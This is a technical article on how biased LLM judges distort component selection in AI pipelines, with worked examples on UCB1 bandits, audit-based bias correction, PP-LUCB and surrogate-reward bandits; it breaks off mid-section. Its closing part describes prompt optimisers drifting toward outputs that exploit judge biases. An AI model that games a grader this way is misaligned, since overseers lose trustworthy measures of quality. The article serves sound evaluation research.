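Iyengar explains the result by giving each answer its own probability of acceptance. A majority vote pushes that probability towards 1 if it is above one half and towards 0 if it is below. Voting therefore helps when most wrong answers fool only a minority of judges. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so the vote accepted those answers. Using different models as judges did not fix this, because they tended to accept the same plausible errors.

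On GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, voting did help the same eight judges. With nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. When the pipeline chose among 64 candidate answers, its accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points. A team could not have predicted from the number of judges or their general quality whether voting would help.

A small trial can show whether repeating the judge's assessments makes its verdicts more accurate. The team takes about 100 outputs it knows are correct and about 100 it knows are incorrect, has the judge assess each one nine times, and calculates J for the first verdict and for the majority verdict. If the two values are nearly the same, one call per output is enough.

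## Testing whether the judge favours one component

A judge that makes errors at the same rate for every solver doesn't change their ranking, but the ranking can reverse if the judge misses one solver's wrong answers more often than another's.

Suppose solver A is right on 70% of tasks and solver B on 65%. The judge passes 90% of correct answers from either one. It fails 70% of A's wrong answers but only 40% of B's, because B's wrong answers are persuasive. The judged pass rates are then

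A: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.72

B: 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.795.

In every 100 tasks, the judge passes 9 wrong answers from A and 21 from B. Judge bias, the average judge score minus true quality, is 0.02 for A and 0.145 for B. This 0.125 difference in bias is larger than A's lead of 0.05 in true quality, so B leads by 0.075 in judge scores.

UCB1 therefore treats B as the better solver. The equal-index calculation gives these figures:

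| Tasks | Share sent to B | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 35 |
| 10,000 | 87% | 437 |
| 100,000 | 97% | 4,859 |

Once UCB1 has settled on B, the pipeline loses about 500 correct answers per 10,000 tasks. More data makes the wrong choice look more certain. With 50 trials of each solver, A has a 19% chance of coming out ahead by luck, but that chance falls to 4% with 200 trials each and to about one in 4,500 with 800.

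B comes out ahead whenever the judge's specificity for B is below about 0.61, so it doesn't have to fall to 0.4, and a drop from 0.7 to 0.61 is realistic. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on the same candidate answers with and without a supporting explanation. A plain explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and deliberately persuasive text lowered it by about the same amount (12.5 points). The rate fell by about 20 points for the open-source judges. But two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

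### Why judge scores alone cannot settle the choice

A team cannot, in general, reliably detect whether the judge favours one component by studying its scores alone. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) proves this for a manager who has to choose among service configurations, such as chatbot variants, using cheap judge scores and expensive human audits. The theorem covers any rule that never audits, however many scores it collects and however it analyses them.

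The proof uses two kinds of option. The judge passes half the outputs of each, but an audit would value those outputs differently:

| Kind of option | Audited quality when the judge passes it | Audited quality when the judge fails it | Average judge score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Overrated | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In one possible world, the judge underrates option 1 and overrates option 2. In the other, it does the reverse. The judge's scores look the same in both worlds, with each option equally likely to pass. A rule that sees only those scores must therefore choose option 1 with the same probability, p, in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. At least one of those probabilities is one half or more, so in the worst case the rule does no better than a coin toss.

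This is a worst-case result. It places no limit on how the judge's errors may differ between options, and a team that can defend such a limit is in a better position. By definition,

true gap = judged gap − difference in judge bias.

If the team knows that the biases of two options differ by at most L, a judged gap larger than L guarantees that the leader is better. With several options, the leader has to beat each rival by more than L, after allowing for random error in the averages. In the two-solver example, B's lead of 0.075 doesn't show that B is better, because the biases differ by 0.125.

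The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an informative judge with the same error rates for every option ranks them correctly, however small the judged gap. But the team needs evidence beyond the scores to show that the error rates are the same.

### What current judges favour

Published measurements give some idea of how large L might be. The broadest recent benchmark is JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (March 2026). It covers twelve biases. For each one, the researchers sampled 500 pairs of responses with a human preference. To test a stylistic bias, they had a model rewrite each pair so that the worse response gained a feature, such as length or a confident tone, and the better one lost it. A second model then checked that the better response was still better, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed.

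They measured how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong after the change. These are the percentages for five of their 18 judges:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Specific detail | Position | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
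| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 61.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 15.5 | 38.5 |

Auto-J, a model fine-tuned for judging, did worse than the general-purpose models. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of robustness. Two reward models (models that output only a score) had almost the same accuracy on the unaltered pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but the changes reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

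The figures for the stronger judges overstate the problem somewhat, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from about 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and the rewriting was designed to give the attractive feature to the worse response. With real solvers, the worse response has that feature only some of the time.

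Findings on length bias seem to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges by adding a fixed, harmless string of padding, and reports a bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. The content of the extra words may explain part of the difference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred an elaborated answer to a terse one in every pair with equal content, yet penalised obvious filler. A solver that adds authoritative-sounding clauses may therefore gain more than one that adds filler.

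Xu and colleagues also tested how much this affects ranking. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of the answers, regardless of quality. Llama-3.1-8B identified only half of the five best answers, and GPT-4o-mini identified 56%. More comparisons didn't help the biased judges, because their rankings converged on the wrong set. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five, but they were tested on only three sets and one set, respectively.

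### Judges and their own model family

A judge's preference for its own model family matters when the options are different models, but less when they are different prompts for the same model, because the preference then applies to all of them.

A judge may rank its own model first because that model is best, so a high rank alone doesn't show bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. The paper compared each answer's rank from its own model with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

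| Judge | Places gained by its own answers | Score difference (0–5 scale) | Rivals ranked below its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column mostly reflects quality. Opus ranked its own answers above nearly all rivals, but the other judges also ranked them first. The score column can mislead a team that uses UCB1. Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher than they did. Terra may score all answers strictly, and uniform strictness does not affect UCB1's choice.

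Hiding the model names didn't remove the preference, and revealing them weakened it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. The judges seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or reasoning conventions. However, Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so their baseline is other models' opinions, not medical correctness.

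*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in older open models, using 9,312 pairwise judgments. An answer from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Yi family won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of its own family than from the other three judges, a gap as large as many differences between reasonable solvers. The paper also shows that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality. Because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's weaker, this comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4). Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers gives both a bias of 7.6 points.

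Other results are mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares judges with human scores of the same answers and finds no detectable family preference for the three model families it covers. The effect can also depend on the task. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges put three different models first on the MT-Bench benchmark, but four of the five ranked the models in the same order on another benchmark, MindEval.

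One easy precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than any of the options. This doesn't remove preferences for length or format, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that verbosity bias varies between model families, so a correction that works for one provider's judge may fail for another's. None of these studies can provide a trustworthy L for a particular pipeline.

### Why the bias is hard to estimate from the judge's own verdicts

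Xu and colleagues argued in July 2026 that pairwise verdicts alone often contain no information about how much a judge favours elaborate answers. If they are right, even when a judge is known to have this bias, we often can't estimate its size from the verdicts and subtract it.

They start from the usual statistical model for comparisons, in which the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer, a, to the second, b, are

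(quality of a − quality of b) + c × (style of a − style of b) + κ.

Here c is how much the judge favours the style, and κ is how much it favours whichever answer comes first. Suppose B's answer is elaborate (style 1), A's is terse (style 0), and the judge prefers B's in 60% of comparisons after averaging over both orders, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. B could be better by 0.4 with no style bias, or A could be better by 0.2 with a style bonus of 0.6 for B. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, as does any other combination of B's quality advantage and style bonus that adds up to 0.4.

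More comparisons don't help. Xu and colleagues varied c over a wide range in 48 sets of real verdicts and found that the model fitted equally well throughout, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A standard correction gives an answer only because it assumes that quality and style are unrelated. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the method found 43% of the best summaries after correcting for length, down from 52%.

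Comparing one solver's longer answers with its shorter ones has the same problem, because the longer answers may also be more complete. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.3 places, and without the physicians' verdicts nobody can tell how much of that improvement was deserved.

Position bias is the exception, because a team can test for it by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If a judge prefers B's answer 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, quality cannot explain the difference. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed, and that 78.8% did for the Gemma judge. Random inconsistency alone can't explain rates this high. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, the two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is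 at most 50%.

Showing every pair in both orders, and counting it as a tie if the judge picks a different output each time, cancels a pure position preference. But it discards any information in the judge's verdicts on the tied pairs, so a judge like Gemma would provide little useful signal. Position bias doesn't arise when the judge scores one output at a time.

Xu and colleagues describe two ways to learn about style bias. The first is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. The two versions have the same quality by construction, so the judge's preference between them reveals c. This method requires control over the wording and tests only the feature that the team thought to vary.

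The second applies a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the original ranking does. With ten or more labels, the method never applied a harmful correction in 60 sets of answers, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. But when the correction would have helped, the method applied it in only 34% of trials with ten labels and 59% with forty.

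### Random flips and a format-only grader

An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, October 2026) shows the difference between a noisy grader and one that measures the wrong thing. Hou made two degraded versions of a program that checks answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. One version reversed its verdict at random with a fixed probability. The other ignored the answer and checked only whether the output had the required format.

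Hou first used each grader to pick the best of 32 answers to the same question, from a model with one billion parameters. The accuracy of the selected answers was as follows:

| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Format only | 21.3% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

Even 10% noise does a lot of harm here, because making one wrong answer among the 32 look right is enough to cause a mistake. A bandit compares averages over many tasks, so random flips largely cancel out.

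Hou's training results are closer to the bandit's situation, since training also averages many scores. With the exact grader as the reward, the model improved from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the noise did no measurable harm. With the format-only grader, two runs reached only 26.0% and 22.5%, although 97% of the outputs had the right format. The exact grader's result comes from a single run, so small differences from it mean little.

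Random flips in the judge's verdicts affect all the components UCB1 chooses among equally. Flipping a share ε of verdicts multiplies the gap between any two components' average rewards by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change their ranking. Comparing two components takes about 1.6 times as many trials at 10% flips as with the exact grader, and about six times as many at 30%.

The format-only grader has no such guarantee. Hou also measured the untrained model under three prompts, which could serve as three options for a bandit:

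| Prompt | Correct | Right format |
|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples | 18.27% | 94.2% |
| Format instructions, no examples | 0.08% | 62.6% |
| Question only | 0.23% | 17.4% |

The format-only grader would find the best prompt here, because the outputs that were most often correct also had the best format. Without the first prompt, it would score a prompt that produced one correct answer in 1,319 45 points higher than another that produced three. Running more trials would not shrink that lead. Real judges usually fall between these two graders, with errors that are partly random and partly tied to features that differ between options.

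### A test before launch

A team can measure the difference in judge bias directly by checking a sample of outputs with a method it trusts.

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from each option, on typical tasks. Don't select them by judge score or because they look suspicious.
2. Have an expert or a full test suite decide whether each output is correct. An expert should not see which option produced it or what the judge decided.
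3. For each output, subtract the audit result from the judge's score, and average these errors for each option.
4. Subtract one option's average error from the other's, and calculate a 95% interval for the difference.

With 200 audits of each solver, the two-solver example would typically give these counts:

| | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 18 | 14 | (18 − 14) / 200 = 0.02 |
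| Solver B | 42 | 13 | (42 − 13) / 200 = 0.145 |

The judge favours B by 0.125, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.21. The counts show that this is because the judge passes far more of B's wrong answers.

The team should then compare this interval with B's lead in judge scores, which it can measure precisely because it can easily collect many scores. If the lead were above the top of the interval, which serves as L, B would be the better solver despite the bias. If the lead were below the bottom, A would be better. B's actual lead of 0.075 lies inside the interval, so the audit has shown that the judge favours B but not yet which solver is better. Settling that requires more audits, or a method that combines audit results efficiently with the judge scores.

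A small audit that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the judge is fair. With 50 audited outputs per solver, the test would miss the bias in this example about 70% of the time. A 90% chance of detecting it requires about 280 per solver. Confirming that one solver leads another can require even more. If the judge disagreed with the audit on 16% of outputs but favoured neither solver, a team would need about 450 audited outputs per solver for an 80% chance of confirming a lead of 0.075.

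If the judge fails the test, the team can try another judge on the same audited outputs, because the correct labels don't depend on the judge. If the team tries many judges this way, one is likely to pass by luck, so the team needs to retest the one it chooses on a fresh sample.

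## Correcting the choice with a limited number of audits

Judge scores alone cannot settle the choice between solvers A and B, and auditing every output would cost too much. A team can combine many scores with a few audits. Ao and colleagues start from an identity that holds for any judge, however biased:

true quality = average judge score + average of (audit result − judge score).

Judge scores are easy to collect in large numbers, so the team can measure the first term precisely. The second term, the correction, is the judge bias with its sign reversed, and the team can measure it only through audits. In the two-solver example, the corrections are −0.02 for A and −0.145 for B. They lower A's judge score from 0.72 to 0.70 and B's from 0.795 to 0.65, so A is better by 0.05.

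### Weighting each audit by its probability

If the team audits a simple random sample of each solver's outputs, the correction is the plain average of the audited differences. Many teams would rather send the doubtful outputs to the expert. That is allowed, but each difference then has to be divided by the probability of that audit:

corrected average = average over all outputs of [judge score + (audit result − judge score) / audit probability].

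For outputs that nobody audited, the second part is zero. An audited output that had a 10% chance of being audited counts ten times, because it also represents nine similar outputs that the expert never saw. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, and OMVV's random oracle checks use it too. The audit probability may depend on anything known before the audit, such as the task type or the judge's score. It must never be zero, and the team has to log it when deciding whether to audit.

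Suppose the team audits every output that the judge fails and 10% of those it passes. In 100 outputs from A, the judge passes 63 correct and 9 wrong ones, and fails 7 correct and 21 wrong ones. For B the figures are 58.5 and 21, then 6.5 and 14. Four ways of using the same audits give these estimates:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the audit results | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Judge scores, overwritten wherever there is an audit | 0.78 | 0.84 |
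| Average judge score plus plain average of the differences | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Average judge score plus weighted differences | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The first three methods all put B ahead. The second is probably the most common in practice, since it looks like fixing the judge's mistakes. It corrects the verdict on every correct answer that the judge failed but on only a tenth of the wrong answers that the judge passed, and B has more of these wrong answers.

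More audits under the same rule don't help, because the unweighted estimates converge on the wrong values. Ao and colleagues' November 2026 revision gives an example with two options whose true qualities are 0.5 and 0.625. Auditing every output the judge scores above 0.5, and 10% of the rest, gives average audit results of about 0.70 and 0.32. A rule that ignores the judge's score can also bias the estimates. If the expert audits a disproportionate share of hard tasks, the average audit result will be too low.

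### When the judge saves audits

A judge reduces the number of audits needed only if the differences between audit and score vary less than the audit results do. For pass-or-fail scores, the variance of the differences is the share of outputs on which judge and audit disagree, minus the square of the bias. For A, that is 0.16 − 0.02², or about 0.160, compared with 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 without a judge. For B, it is 0.275 − 0.145², or about 0.254, compared with 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.228 without a judge.

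To make the true gap of 0.05 two standard errors wide, the team needs this many random audits of each solver:

audits = (variance for A + variance for B) / 0.025².

| | Variance, A | Variance, B | Audits per solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0.210 | 0.228 | 700 |
| The judge in the example | 0.160 | 0.254 | 660 |
| The same judge with reduced weight | 0.131 | 0.199 | 530 |
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.9 for both | 0.065 | 0.067 | 210 |

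The judge in the example saves almost no audits. For B, it disagrees with the audit so often that using it makes the estimate less precise than the expert's results alone. A judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.9 cuts the number of audits by 70% because it is accurate on individual outputs. Treating both solvers alike isn't enough, since a judge that passed outputs by coin toss would do that and still make the estimate worse.

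The third row uses a refinement from Ao and colleagues, who let the estimate rely on the judge only as far as past audits justify. In its simplest form,

corrected average = w × average judge score + average of (audit result − w × judge score).

Any weight w fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, because the terms containing w cancel. Setting w = 0 uses the audits alone, and w = 1 gives the original correction. The best weight is the covariance of the score and the audit result divided by the variance of the score, which is about 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The team can estimate this weight from earlier audits, as long as it fixes the weight for each output before deciding whether to audit that output.

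If the true gap between two solvers is two standard errors, the better one comes out ahead about 98% of the time. Showing a publishable difference takes more audits, about twice as many for an 80% chance that a 95% interval excludes zero.

The calculation also treats the average judge scores as known exactly, which is reasonable with tens of thousands of scores per solver but optimistic with 1,000. For the accurate judge, the number of audits needed rises from 210 to about 220 with 10,000 scores per solver, and to about 415 with 1,000. For the judge in the example, it rises only from 660 to about 690 even with 1,000 scores per solver, because the scores contributed little to that estimate's precision.

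### PP-LUCB

The calculation above fixes the number of audits in advance. PP-LUCB, which Ao and colleagues published in March 2026, decides as it goes which options to run, which outputs to audit and when to stop. The name stands for "prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bound". Its aim is best-arm identification, not low regret. After a first trial of every option, it repeats these steps:

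1. Compute each option's corrected average and a confidence interval around it.
2. Call the option with the highest corrected average the leader, and the other option with the highest upper limit the challenger.
3. Stop and choose the leader if its lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others.
4. Otherwise run the leader and the challenger on a fresh task each, and have the judge score both outputs.
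5. Decide at random whether to audit each output. Make the probability proportional to the judge's typical error on outputs of that kind, but never lower than a set minimum.
6. Record the results and the audit probabilities.

In step 1, PP-LUCB uses confidence sequences because it checks the intervals after every round, and ordinary 95% intervals would cause too many false stops. Confidence sequences are wide enough to contain the true value throughout the run with 95% probability. In a simulation of 1,000 sequences of scores, they did so for 98.8% of the sequences.

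"Typical error" in step 5 means the root mean square of the difference between audit and score, which PP-LUCB estimates from earlier audits of similar outputs. Each group of outputs adds to the variance of the correction in proportion to its mean squared error divided by its audit probability. For a fixed average audit rate, the total variance is smallest when each group's audit probability is proportional to its typical error. If the mean squared error is five times as large on billing questions as on password resets, the audit rate for billing questions should be about 2.2 times as high, the square root of five.

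The minimum audit rate is a compromise. It must be above zero, because a bias of any size could go undetected in a group that nobody audits. But at a minimum of 1%, a single audited mistake can count a hundred times, which makes the estimate erratic.

### How much the targeting saves

The main simulation had four options with true pass rates of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A judge call cost 1 unit and an audit cost 20. A run cost 1,552 units on average when audits were spread uniformly and 809 when PP-LUCB targeted them. Savings were similar when the gaps between pass rates were larger, ranging from 48% to 50% across all the simulations, with comparable accuracy.

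The simulated judge was unusually good, though. Its score was the true result, 0 or 1, plus 0.1 and a little random noise, so a cut-off at 0.6 would have separated right from wrong with fewer than one mistake in a thousand. Other tests in the same paper show smaller savings. In a second simulation, adaptive auditing was about 10% cheaper than a fixed rate. In a third, the judge was more reliable on one kind of task than on another, and adaptive auditing saved 7.8% when it had to learn the difference and 21.2% when it was given the difference from the start.

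In a test with two real models on mathematics problems, targeting audits with the adaptive rule cost more than auditing a fixed 10% of outputs. The adaptive rule reached a decision after 97 outputs, compared with 183 for the fixed rate, but it audited 40% of its outputs. At the paper's prices, the adaptive rule cost about 870 units and the fixed rate about 560. Every run chose the correct model, but this is weak evidence for either method because one model was right on every problem and the other on only 7%.

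Auditing by verdict would also help little with solvers A and B. The judge is wrong about 26% of the B outputs it passes and 32% of those it fails. Because these rates are so close, auditing by verdict would save less than 1% of the audits of B. For A, it would save about 3%. A team should look for large differences in the judge's reliability before building anything more complicated than a random sample.

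Ao and colleagues also simulated a version without audits, using a judge whose bias differed between options. This version never found the best option, as the impossibility result would suggest. A bias large enough to rank the wrong option first will produce the same wrong choice every time, so the 0% success rate doesn't measure how often real judges are that biased.

### The customer-support test

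In its best-known test, PP-LUCB chose among three options for sorting support tickets into five priority levels. The options were gpt-5-nano with a short prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a prompt asking for a detailed analysis, and gpt-5.2-chat with step-by-step reasoning. The score was accuracy minus a penalty for long responses. With 10% of outputs audited and at most 200 evaluations per run, PP-LUCB correctly chose gpt-5-nano in all 40 runs. Ao and colleagues describe this as cutting audit costs by about 90%.

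The 90% figure follows from the 10% audit rate, since the comparison is with auditing everything. The task was also easier than it looks. All three options were about 85% accurate, and the differences in their final scores (0.852, 0.284 and 0.682) came from the length penalty, which a program can compute without an expert. The judge's prompt also contained the ticket's true priority, which a deployed judge would not have.

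A harder test used human preferences among six chatbots from the MT-Bench benchmark. PP-LUCB found the best chatbot in 20% of runs with a 5% audit rate and in 45% with a 50% audit rate. Guessing would find it 17% of the time. No run reached the stopping condition within 200 steps.

A more general problem with the stopping rule is that the experiments presumably used narrower intervals than the March paper defines, and the proof doesn't cover those. In the main simulation, 1,552 units cover about 520 outputs at a 10% audit rate. Even if the two leading options had shared all of these outputs, the paper's intervals would still extend about 3 in each direction, for a quantity between 0 and 1. No run could have stopped that early with intervals this wide.

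The November revision includes a simulation with exact intervals and a minimum audit rate of 5%. Four options had pass rates of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. After 2,000 rounds, none of the 1,000 runs had stopped, and the average interval was 11 units wide. But the average loss from picking the current leader had fallen to 0.013, from 0.069 after 100 rounds. The corrected average is therefore a sound basis for choosing an option long before PP-LUCB can certify the choice. A team with a few hundred audits will do better with a random sample of planned size and an ordinary interval, checked once.

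### One label for several options

An audit sometimes provides a label that applies to every option. If the expert records the correct category of a customer's question, the team can use that label to grade any solver that answered the question. A team with stored tasks can then run every option on every task and ask the expert to label only the tasks where the outputs differ. Where the outputs agree, the options are all right or all wrong, so a label would not affect the comparison.

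Ao and colleagues tried this on 385 banking questions from a public dataset, BANKING77. The four options were two models, each with two prompts, and they sorted the questions into 77 categories with accuracies from 86% to 95%. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the questions, so only labels for the other 47 could change how the options ranked. Finding an option within one percentage point of the best on this set took 222 labels on average with random labelling, 28 when only the disagreements were labelled, and 24 with a further rule that chose among the disagreements. With the cost of running all four options included, labelling only the disagreements was 82% cheaper than random labelling, and the further rule cut the remaining cost by another 9%. Skipping the unanimous questions, which takes one line of code, therefore produced nearly all of the saving.

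The saving depends on outputs that can be compared exactly. Two essays or programs are almost never identical, so an expert usually has to judge each one separately. The labels also measure only the differences in accuracy between options. Estimating the chosen option's absolute accuracy still requires a random sample that includes questions on which all the options agree.

### Corrected scores as a reward for UCB1

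A live bandit can use each output's corrected score as its reward. These rewards average to the true quality, so UCB1 would eventually favour A, but they no longer lie between 0 and 1. With a 10% audit rate, an output that the judge passes and the expert fails earns 1 − 1/0.1 = −9, and one with the opposite verdicts earns 10. The usual exploration bonus would be far too small for this range. A single −9 among an option's first 50 trials would lower its average by 0.2, and the option might hardly run again.

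Hoeffding's inequality requires a bonus in proportion to the range, which is now 19 times as large. For audits at a fixed random rate, a separate bonus for the correction is tighter:

index = average judge score + average audited difference + √(2 ln t / n) + 2√(2 ln t / m),

where n counts the option's scores and m its audits. The last term has a factor of 2 because a difference can be anything from −1 to 1. If m is a tenth of n, the two bonuses together are about 7.3 times UCB1's usual one. Matching the bonus to the actual variance of B's corrected rewards would bring that down to about 3.3 times, at the price of the proof.

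Even with this smallest bonus, the equal-index calculation gives B 454 of the first 1,000 tasks, close to an even split. Over 100,000 tasks, B gets about 22,000, and the pipeline loses 1,100 correct answers. It would lose 4,859 by trusting the judge, but the correction takes 10,000 audits. A fixed test with 1,300 random audits of each solver would usually identify the better one with about a quarter as many audits, and the pipeline could then send it every task. Continuous correction makes sense mainly when audits are cheap or the options keep changing.

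### Bandits with surrogate rewards

Related work calls an easily obtained stand-in for the true reward a surrogate reward. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of UCB that combines true rewards with a model's predictions. The predictions may have any bias, because the method uses only their correlation with the true rewards. The weight w above works on the same principle, and both help little when the correlation is weak.

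In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) consider a router that picks one language model for each query. The router observes that model's true reward, and a predictor trained on past results estimates the rewards some of the other models would have received. Their first algorithm, CABS-C, subtracts an estimated bias from each prediction and pools the corrected predictions with the true rewards. If there are ten models and each query comes with predictions for four of those not chosen, the main term of the regret bound is the same as it would be with only two models. A second term grows with the noise in the predictions and can cancel this improvement.

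Their second algorithm, CABS-D, guards against bad predictions. It runs CABS-C alongside an ordinary contextual bandit that learns only from true rewards, and relies more on whichever has predicted better. Its regret grows no faster than the better algorithm's.

Both papers assume that the true reward is observed after every choice, but in a pipeline with a judge and an occasional expert, it is observed for only a few outputs in a hundred. The bias correction in CABS-C also assumes that each model's bias is the same for every query. The judge in the two-solver example violates this assumption because it overrates B's wrong answers and slightly underrates its correct ones. Its bias towards B is about −0.03 on tasks that B gets right 90% of the time and +0.32 on those it gets right 40% of the time. The average bias is therefore enough for choosing a single solver for all tasks but not for choosing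 one per task.

### Audits that arrive late

The order in which experts return their audits may depend on what they find. If wrong answers take longer to check than right ones, the early results will be too favourable. Suppose the experts have returned all the audits of B's correct answers but only half the audits of its wrong ones. B's estimated quality would then be 79% instead of 65%.

Ao and colleagues describe two safe ways to handle outstanding audits. The first is to use only the outputs that come before an option's first output with an outstanding audit. The second is to use all the audits that have come back, and widen the interval by the number of outstanding audits divided by (minimum audit rate × number of outputs). With 20 audits outstanding, 1,000 outputs and a minimum rate of 10%, that adds 0.2 on each side, so the second method is useful only when the backlog is very short.

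Requesting more audits can even delay the decision. Ao and colleagues simulated a review queue in which a wrong answer took five units of time to check and a correct one took one unit. A run succeeded if it could certify an option within 0.05 of the best before it had used 20,000 outputs. These are the successes in 200 runs:

| Outputs per unit of time | Auditors | 40% audited | 70% audited | All audited |
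|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 183 | 199 | 133 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 165 | 16 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 183 | 200 | 169 |

With one auditor and the faster stream, auditing everything left about 13,000 requests unanswered at the end. A team should set its audit rate based on how many audits its experts can finish in a week.

### Auditors who make mistakes

The correction treats the audit as the truth. Ao and colleagues leave auditor errors to future work, but the effect of random errors is easy to calculate. If experts give the wrong verdict at random in 5% of audits, the measured gap between A and B shrinks from 0.05 to 0.045, the differences become noisier, and the number of audits needed per solver rises from 660 to about 920.

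Mistakes that favour one solver are worse, because the correction passes them on in full. B's wrong answers are persuasive, and experts in a hurry may accept some of them too. If they accept one in seven of B's wrong answers and none of A's, A's measured lead disappears, and further audits won't restore it.

Having a second expert repeat a random share of the audits helps detect carelessness. Two experts who each make independent mistakes 5% of the time will disagree on about 9.5% of outputs. Repeating an audit won't catch an answer that fools both experts, so some audits should use a different method, such as running the code or looking up the source. The team should also assign experts to outputs at random. If a strict expert audits most of solver A's outputs and a lenient one audits most of solver B's, A will look worse relative to B than it is.

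## When new variants are created to raise the judge's score

In the examples so far, solver variants A, B and C existed before the judge scored them and did not change afterwards. Many teams now use a language model to write new solver prompts, keep the ones that score well, and ask it for more like them.

The damage a judge's errors can do depends on where the options come from. With a short fixed list, at worst one of a few options wrongly comes first. A long list gives luck and bias more chances to put the wrong option first. If an optimiser keeps refilling the list with variations on high-scoring options, the options shift towards what the judge rewards.

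### Fixed lists, short and long

UCB1 decides which option runs next but doesn't edit prompts, so it can't create new ways to raise the judge's score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about picking the best of several sampled outputs, since the selector can only return an output the model has already produced. A weakness in the judge therefore does no harm if none of the options exploits it.

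But UCB1 will favour an option that already exploits a bias in the judge, as it did with solver B and its persuasive wrong answers. A longer list is more likely to contain such an option. If one solver prompt in 50 has a style that the judge badly overrates, a list of three prompts has about a 6% chance of including at least one, and a list of 100 has about an 87% chance.

### The best of many looks better than it is

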